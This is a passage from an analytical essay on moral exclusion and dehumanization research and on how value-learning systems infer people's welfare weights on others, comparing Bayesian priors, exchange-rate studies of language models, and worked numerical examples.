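Vaes (2026) points out that people can dehumanize those they like, as studies of sexualized women have found, and can dehumanize others without literally seeing them as animals or objects. If so, most of what researchers measure as dehumanization is milder than the belief in a subhuman essence that Smith describes. This milder form may work like any other cue that lowers the weight people give to someone's welfare. In one study that Bruneau, Kteily and Laustsen cite, Italians who attributed fewer uniquely human traits to Haitians were less willing to help them after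 a disaster, and lower empathy accounted for the entire link between the two.

Indifference can also end quickly. Donations to refugees rose tenfold in the week after newspapers published a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Europe. The donors may have begun to include refugees in their moral circle, or they may only have begun to notice them, as with the man who reads an article about the workers who make his shoes. We can't tell which from the size of the increase.

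The psychologist Harriet Over challenged this line of research in 2021, arguing that people often hate their victims while seeing them as human. The villains on the Moral Expansiveness Scale seem to fit her description. Murderers ranked below bees, but people don't think murderers are less evolved than bees. They blame murderers because they are human beings who could have acted otherwise. People can therefore be excluded from moral concern without being rated low on a scale from ape to human, and a low rating doesn't prove that they are excluded.

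### One person or a hundred dogs

Trade-offs are a more direct test than ratings because, if people give each outsider even a little weight, a large enough number of outsiders should outweigh one insider. In the study of people and dogs that Marshall and colleagues describe, most adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs. How much more confident should this make us that adults have a boundary?

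Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an adult gives a dog's life zero weight compared with a person's. Otherwise the weight is somewhere between 1 and one in a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. There are six factors of ten in that range, and refusing to save 100 dogs rules out the first two. The probability of a zero weight is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 4/6) = 0.6

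If the adult also refuses to save 10,000 dogs, it rises to 0.75. Each refusal makes a boundary more likely, but the probability depends on how small we thought a weight could be in the first place. If weights of one in a trillion are possible, refusing 10,000 dogs is much less impressive. (With twelve factors of ten instead of six, the probability rises only to 0.6.)

This calculation assumes that people pay attention to the number of dogs. If an adult sees 100 dogs as much the same as ten, they might refuse any number while still giving each dog a fair amount of weight.

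An adult who would save one person over any number of dogs may still have some moral concern for dogs. She may think that a human life always comes first, but that dogs matter a great deal when no human life is at stake. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after dictionaries, which list every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. She would save 100 dogs over one dog, and might pay a vet $2,000 to save her own. No single welfare weight describes her, because she weighs a dog's life against money but not against a human life.

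A trade-off against human lives can suggest a boundary between people and dogs, but it can't show that dogs are outside the moral circle. To test that, a researcher has to ask people to weigh dogs' lives against something trivial. Results from the Moral Expansiveness Scale suggest that most people would save the dogs. The scale doesn't include dogs, but chimpanzees, dolphins and cows each averaged 1.3 points, somewhat above the fringes.

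Results about animals may not apply to excluded people. People can rank an animal below a human because they think its mind is simpler, which isn't why they exclude a murderer. They also don't usually think a dog deserves to suffer, so negative weights are less likely for animals. Saying humans come before dogs is socially acceptable, but someone who would let any number of foreigners die to save one compatriot might not admit it.

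Data from the first study of the Moral Expansiveness Scale support some of this caution. The table shows how strongly people's scores for various categories correlated with their scores for villains and for the out-group.

| | Villains | Out-group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stigmatized people | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| More sentient animals | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Less sentient animals | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Plants | 0.02 | 0.21 |

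People who included more animals in their moral circle also tended to include foreigners and political opponents, but were no more likely to include murderers. People like the animal advocate in the Convergence Analysis essay, who cared about animals but not criminals, may therefore be quite common. We might learn something from experiments with dogs about how people treat ordinary outsiders, but probably not much about how they treat people they blame.

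### A statistical test for categories

Taxometric analysis is a statistical method for deciding whether people or things fall into separate categories or along a continuum. Researchers could apply it to moral exclusion by having participants rate many kinds of people from 0 to 10 on the three attitudes in Opotow's account of inclusion: fairness, sharing and sacrifice.

Suppose there are two categories of people, those who count and those who don't, who average 7 and 1 respectively on both sharing and sacrifice. Suppose also that the two ratings are unrelated within each category. Nearly all targets with very low fairness ratings will be people who don't count, so their sharing and sacrifice ratings will hardly vary together. Targets with middling fairness ratings will include both categories, so their sharing and sacrifice ratings will vary together strongly, because people who count are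 high on both and people who don't are low on both.

The covariance, which measures this, is p(1 − p) × 6 × 6, where p is the share of targets who count and 6 is the gap between the categories on each rating. It is 9 when the categories are evenly mixed but only 1.7 when 95% of the targets are excluded, so a peak at middle levels of fairness suggests two categories. If concern is a continuum, the covariance should be roughly the same at every level of fairness.

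Neither Crimston and colleagues nor Harris and Fiske ran a test of this kind. The existing ratings of villains wouldn't be ideal for one, because so many are zero. Ratings that are all zero can't vary together, and this can make a continuum look like two categories. Researchers would need questions on which even people who despise murderers give different answers, such as whether a murderer in prison should get painkillers, a lawyer or a visit from his mother.

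## How each answer changes a model that learns human values

Value learning is the attempt to build computer systems that infer what people value from their choices and then act on it. For example, if a woman pays $3 extra for coffee from a firm that treats its growers well, a shopping assistant might infer that she cares about the growers and take tea growers into account when it orders her tea. To do this, it needs a welfare weight for people she has never met. The three views of exclusion differ on whether that weight can be zero, and the assistant may have to act in situations where nobody has seen her choose.

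### Inferring weights on other people

The usual method infers a person's weights from their choices, using a model of how weights affect choices. The system calculates how likely the observed choice would be under each possible weight, then shifts probability towards the weights that fit. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a man's weight on a colleague being 0.4 or 0.1, and then observes him pay $2 so that the colleague gets $10. If the chance of paying is 1/(1 + e^(2 − 10w)), where w is the weight, it is 88% for the higher weight and 27% for the lower one. The probability of the higher weight rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

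Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, used this method to model how children learn morality. In their model, people put weights on six relationships instead of learning a separate weight for every individual. The relationships are self, kin, in-group, direct reciprocity (friends and others who return favours), indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community) and all people. Each relationship either holds or doesn't. The weight on a particular person is the sum of the weights on the relationships that hold, plus a term for personal attachment. Leaving that term aside, if a woman puts 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people, her brother gets 0.7, another member of her group gets 0.3 and an outsider gets 0.1.

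So concern falls in steps but stays above zero, because everybody comes under "all people" and the model gives every relationship a positive weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues consider the inclination to give others some weight part of the universal core of human morality. They also call their choice of priors provisional, so we shouldn't treat the absence of a zero weight as a finding. Only a negative attachment term can cancel the positive weight. They set it to −1 to represent hatred, which makes the total negative, and a total of exactly zero would require an attachment of exactly −0.1 to the outsider.

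*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to self-driving cars, which would learn from people's judgments how much weight to give each feature of a dilemma.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how finely people judge each other's weights. They had 83 people predict the choices of four computer characters, whose weights on the other player were 1, 0, −1 and 0. The fourth character differed from the second in preferring to lose money. A model in which observers place others anywhere on a fine grid of weights predicted the answers much better than any of over 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types. Its error score was 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of those models.

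This result concerns how people see the motives of others, not whom they care about, so it doesn't directly support the gradual view. It also held when each weight could take only five values, half a unit apart, which is too coarse to distinguish a weight of 0.01 from zero.

In a second experiment, 73 students chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another student. Stanley and colleagues report that those who cared about both players weighted their own payoff about nine times as much as the other's. That figure is the average of 30 people's ratios, and a few extreme ratios can raise it a lot. On average, the same people put 75.5% of their weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one. A system that used the first figure would give a fellow student a welfare weight of 0.11, while one that used the second would give 0.32.

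What an act reveals also depends on the relationship between the people involved. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) examined how people interpret food sharing, where one person might fetch a second fork to avoid the other's saliva. It reports that the intimacy of the relationship changed what observers inferred about desires and costs. A system that ignored relationships could mistake politeness between strangers for a lack of interest in the food, or in each other.

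### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers have also turned the method on language models, to find out what weights a model's own choices imply. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a curve to each kind of outcome, such as saving N lives in some country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two such curves can be used to calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. If both countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 3, the ratio is e³, or about 20 to one. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

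Like the hyperbola, the formula nearly rules out exclusion before it is fitted to any data. As long as a is above zero for both countries, some number of lives in one equals one life in the other. A model that gave a group no weight would have a = 0 for that group, because saving more of its members would make no difference, but an estimate from noisy choices would almost never be exactly zero.

The rates may also reflect the format of the questions more than the model's values, because GPT-4o had to pick one of two options in those experiments. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. A forced choice can make a slight preference, or a habit of answering in a certain way, look like a difference in how much the model values different lives.

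*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) questions whether a model has one set of rates, and compares each model's rankings of outcomes across five deployment contexts, with 122,500 votes per model. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave away an average of 49.1% of its money when one word in the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1% when that word was changed to selfish.

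The fitted values also don't seem to motivate a model the way a welfare weight is supposed to motivate a person. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no sign that models did better work when it served an outcome they preferred, such as saving more lives. It therefore seems safer to treat these exchange rates as summaries of answers to a particular kind of question.

### Three priors

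A prior is what a system believes about the weights before it sees any choices. Each view of exclusion suggests a different one.

The gradual view fits a continuous shrinkage prior, under which most weights are very small, a few are large, and none is exactly zero. The best-known example is the horseshoe. To draw a weight from it, you draw a spread, λ, from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values, then draw the weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation λ. As *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) explains, the horseshoe's density is infinite at zero and has heavy tails. The horseshoe also allows negative weights, so a strict version of the gradual view, with every weight positive, would keep only the positive half.

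The boundary view corresponds to a category variable that is either on or off for a whole class of people. When it is off for foreigners, every foreigner gets a weight of zero.

The two-part view fits a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is a lump of probability at zero, for people who don't count, and the slab spreads the remaining probability over the weights that people who do count might have. The discount curve could supply the slab, so that closer people tend to get larger weights. The designer has to choose the probability that someone counts or let the system estimate it. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017) describes versions that use a narrow spike around zero instead of a lump exactly at zero. Those versions would also suit the gradual view, since they only sort weights into very small and larger ones.

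The choice of prior affects what the system infers from a few refusals. Suppose a man helps people who count to him 90% of the time and people who don't 10% of the time, and the system starts with a 10% probability that any given person doesn't count. It then observes him refuse two members of an ethnic group, once each. With a single switch for the group, each refusal multiplies the odds of exclusion by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1. The system now assigns a 90% probability to his excluding the whole group and only an 18% probability to his helping a third member. With a separate spike for each person, the probability of exclusion rises to 50% for the two he refused but stays at 10% for the third, whom he has an 82% probability of helping.

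If the man is prejudiced, the first system has learned this quickly, but if he only quarrelled with two people who happened to belong to the same group, it has wrongly inferred that he is prejudiced. A designer could combine the two priors by giving each person a spike whose size depends on their group.

The choice between a horseshoe and a spike may not matter much with ordinary data. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* reports that the two have performed comparably in a variety of experiments, as we would expect if weights of 0.001 and zero lead to the same choices at everyday stakes. But the choice may matter for a system that has to plan for a famine or a pandemic, where the stakes are much higher.

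### Adding up eight billion people

Small weights can add up when a decision affects everyone. Suppose a policy would give every person on Earth one unit of welfare. To find out how much this is worth to somebody with k = 0.05, we can add up the hyperbola's weights for everyone from number 1 to number 8 billion. The total is about

(1/k) × ln(k × 8,000,000,000) = 20 × ln(4 × 10⁸) = 396

so the policy is worth 396 times as much to this person as one unit for themselves. On an exponential curve with the same k, where the weight on number N is e^(−0.05N), the total is only about 20. The table adds two more curves. One is a hyperbola with a gate that closes after number 100. The other puts an exponent of 0.5 on social distance, which is within the range that Ishii and Eisen estimated for groups of students, and has k = 0.224 so that number 20 still gets a weight of 0.5.

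| Curve | Weight on number 100 | Total for the first 100 people | Total for 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0.007 | 19 | 20 |
| Hyperbola, gate closed after 100 | 0.17 | 35 | 35 |
| Hyperbola | 0.17 | 35 | 396 |
| Hyperbola with exponent 0.5 | 0.31 | 42 | 800,000 |

For the first 100 people, the largest total is about twice the smallest. For everyone, it is about 40,000 times the smallest.

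None of these totals measures anyone's concern for humanity. The curves describe answers about people ranked 1 to 100, but 91% of the hyperbola's total comes from people ranked beyond 100. N is also only a rank, and nobody can identify their four-billionth-closest person. People asked whether they would give up $396 so that everyone on Earth could have a dollar would probably answer based more on how they felt about the question than on any sum of weights.

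But a system that acts on inferred weights will compute a total like this, whether or not its designers meant it to. If the policy left the system's user 100 units worse off, a system with the plain hyperbola would support it and one with the exponential would oppose it. The designers might have chosen one curve over the other because it fit questionnaire data slightly better.

Excluding most of humanity can reduce the total weight a person gives to others by less than a quarter. Suppose a man's 80 million compatriots are the 80 million people closest to him, and he gives everybody else a weight of zero. He has excluded 99% of humanity, but the hyperbola's total falls only from 396 to 304, because the hyperbola gave most of the weight to people close to him. In a decision that affects only foreigners, however, the total falls from 92 to zero.

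### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose a million people place zero weight on the victims of a distant war, but a charity's planning system uses a prior in which every weight is positive. These people refuse to give a dollar when it would do $1,000 worth of good, so the system estimates that their weight on each victim is 0.0005. The charity then finds a way to do $5,000 worth of good with each dollar. At the estimated weight, giving a dollar would be worth $2.50 to each person, so the system predicts a million dollars in donations. The charity hires trucks, but nobody donates. The system cuts its estimate to 0.0001 and makes the same mistake the next time the benefit rises far enough, because its prior implies that some benefit would always be large enough to make these people give.

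The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the donors have weights of 0.0005 but the system has concluded that they exclude the victims, it won't ask them for money. They would have given, but the system is no longer collecting the evidence that could show this.

A model with smooth weights can also miss a sudden change. Suppose a man has helped a colleague 20 times out of 20, then decides that the colleague is a traitor and refuses three times in a row. A system that estimates one fixed chance of help, and starts with every value equally likely, now predicts help with a probability of (20 + 1)/(23 + 2), or 84%. A second system includes a 1% chance before each occasion that the colleague has stopped mattering to the man. As before, it uses a 90% chance of help if the colleague matters to him and 10% if not. The probability that the colleague no longer matters rises to 9% after the first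 refusal, 51% after the second and 90% after the third. The system then predicts about an 18% chance of help next time.

Discarding old choices would make the smooth system respond faster, but it would also make the system overreact when the man was having a bad week. The second system will infer a change of category from any three refusals in a row, even if they have an ordinary cause such as an empty bank account.

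Changes of this kind can spread from one person to a whole class. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people adjust their moral principles to fit their feelings about individuals. In their simulations, when a learner became attached to an outsider who belonged to no cooperative group, it could reconcile that attachment with its principles only by giving high weight to all people. A system that tracked each relationship separately would record one new friendship but miss the change in how its user regarded everyone else.

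A prior that allows only positive weights also makes a model record hostility as indifference. If a man's true weight on his rival is −0.5, the closest available value is just above zero. Suppose his calendar assistant can book a meeting at ten or at two, which suit him equally well, but the later time would make the rival miss his daughter's recital. With a weight just above zero, the assistant books ten, although the man would have picked two. This error lets the rival attend the recital, but if the system were screening people for a job that gave them power over the rival, it would miss the hostility that is a reason to reject this man.

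Negative weights may be too common to ignore. In the second experiment by Stanley and colleagues, about a third of the students had negative weights on the other player, even though that player was a fellow student and not an enemy. Some of these estimates may be noise, since the average weight was only 0.05. Even so, a model that doesn't allow negative weights would miss any that are real, because, as the researchers put it, "a utility function can only recover distinctions it is capable of representing".

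### Why multiplying zero corrects nothing

Designers who know that their data reflect a prejudice might correct for it by multiplying the weights of neglected people by some factor. If users give each member of a minority a weight of 0.02 and everyone else 0.2, multiplying the minority's weights by 10 makes them equal to the rest. But an inferred weight of zero stays at zero whatever the factor is, and a group whose members all have zero weight has a total weight of zero, however large the group is.

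Changing the units makes no difference either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choices reveal only exchange rates between outcomes, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no prediction. The usual way to set the scale is to make the weights sum to one. This turns weights of 3, 1 and 0 into 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the excluded person still has a weight of 0.

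A system that learns how much weight people give to others can't learn a weight that its prior rules out, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it fits the evidence, and a probability of zero stays at zero. If the designer has ruled out any concern for foreigners, the system will treat every gift to a foreigner as a mistake. If the designer has instead ruled out weights of exactly zero, the system will never conclude that anyone is excluded, no matter how many refusals it observes. A spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on a weight of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other weights, lets the system learn either way, as long as the probability of zero is strictly between 0 and 1.

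A designer can raise a weight of zero only by adding to it. The "all people" term in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues does this by giving everyone a minimum weight before any is added for group or kinship. But if a user's choices imply a weight of zero and the designer adds 0.1, the 0.1 is the designer's moral judgment, not something the system learned about the user.

### Questions that separate the models

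A system that can ask questions can find out which model is right without waiting for a famine. The models mostly predict the same everyday choices, so the system should ask questions where their predictions differ. The table shows how three people who give different weights to a stranger would answer four questions if they made no mistakes.

| Question | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0 | Weight −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
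| Would you pay $5 for them to get $10? | No | No | No |
| Would you pay $1 for them to get $75? | Yes | No | No |
| Should they get $10, at no cost to you? | Yes | Don't care | No |
| Would you pay $1 to make them lose $10? | No | No | Yes |

The first question is like most favours people are asked to do for strangers, and the answer doesn't show which of the three types someone is. The third question separates all three, but only if people can answer "don't care". Without that option, a person with a weight of zero has to choose yes or no at random, and a system given only one answer would mistake indifference for kindness or spite.

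A set of questions can easily miss hostility. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, two computer characters cared equally about their own money, but one was indifferent to the other player and one wanted that player to lose. They made the same choice in six of the eight situations. In the other two, one option gave the chooser two more points and the other player four more, and the hostile character gave up the two points to prevent the other player's gain.

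To find out whether a zero weight applies to one person or to a whole category, the system should ask the same question about other members of the group, including some whom the user knows well. If a single switch excludes the whole category, the user should give the same answer for all of them. The system can also change only the person's category. Suppose a user won't give up a dollar for a prisoner to get $75, and the system then tells the user that a court has cleared the man. If being a suspected thief had merely lowered the prisoner's weight, the weight should rise by the amount it lost. If the two-part view is right, it should jump to the ordinary weight for someone at his social distance. The system can tell these predictions apart only if it already has an estimate of how much suspicion lowers the weight of people who do count, so it should also ask about a friend who is under suspicion.

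Answering questions is easier than making real sacrifices, and people may lie about whom they exclude. The system could therefore include a few real choices that require a small sacrifice, such as whether to forward a lost parcel to someone in the group.

### Describing exclusion and adopting it

An accurate model of a prejudiced person has to include the prejudice. If a landlord never rents to members of some minority, a system that predicts his decisions should predict those refusals. But it doesn't follow that a system that chooses tenants for him should refuse them too, because it would then be treating the zero weight inferred for their interests as a goal, rather than just as a correct description of him.

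Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues separate these steps. Their learner first infers the values of the people around it, then moves its own values towards those of the people it cares about. The model of self-driving cars separates the steps less, since Kim and colleagues want the car's trade-offs to reflect the ones people make. If most people gave no weight to some group of pedestrians, a car that reflected their trade-offs would give that group no weight either.

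One argument for copying users' weights is that designers have no special authority to overrule them. If designers quietly built their own concern for foreigners into a system that plans a user's charity budget, the system would spend his money according to their values. The argument is a serious one when the user is spending his own money, but it is much weaker when the decision harms people who had no say in it, such as the landlord's applicants.

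Copying can also misrepresent the user. The shopkeeper cared a little about outsiders and turned them away in public only because she feared losing business. A system that learned from her public refusals would mistake her neighbours' rule for her own values and infer that she gave outsiders' interests a weight of zero. It would then refuse the outsider who needed medicine, although she would have served him.

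If a system learns values from the people it cares about, a very small weight and a zero can lead to completely different results. Suppose a learner is firmly attached to two insiders, each with a weight of 1, who give outsiders no weight at all. There are also 20 outsiders, who each put a weight of 0.6 on all people. In a simplified version of the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the learner's new weight on outsiders is the average of everyone's values, with each person counting in proportion to the learner's current weight on them. If that current weight on outsiders is x, the new one is

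(20 × 0.6 × x) / (2 + 20x)

If the learner starts by giving outsiders a weight of 0.01, that weight rises to 0.05, then 0.21, then 0.41, and settles at 0.5, because the more weight outsiders have, the more the learner learns from them. A starting weight of zero never changes, because the learner averages only the opinions of people it already gives weight to, and so leaves out the outsiders' opinion that everyone matters.
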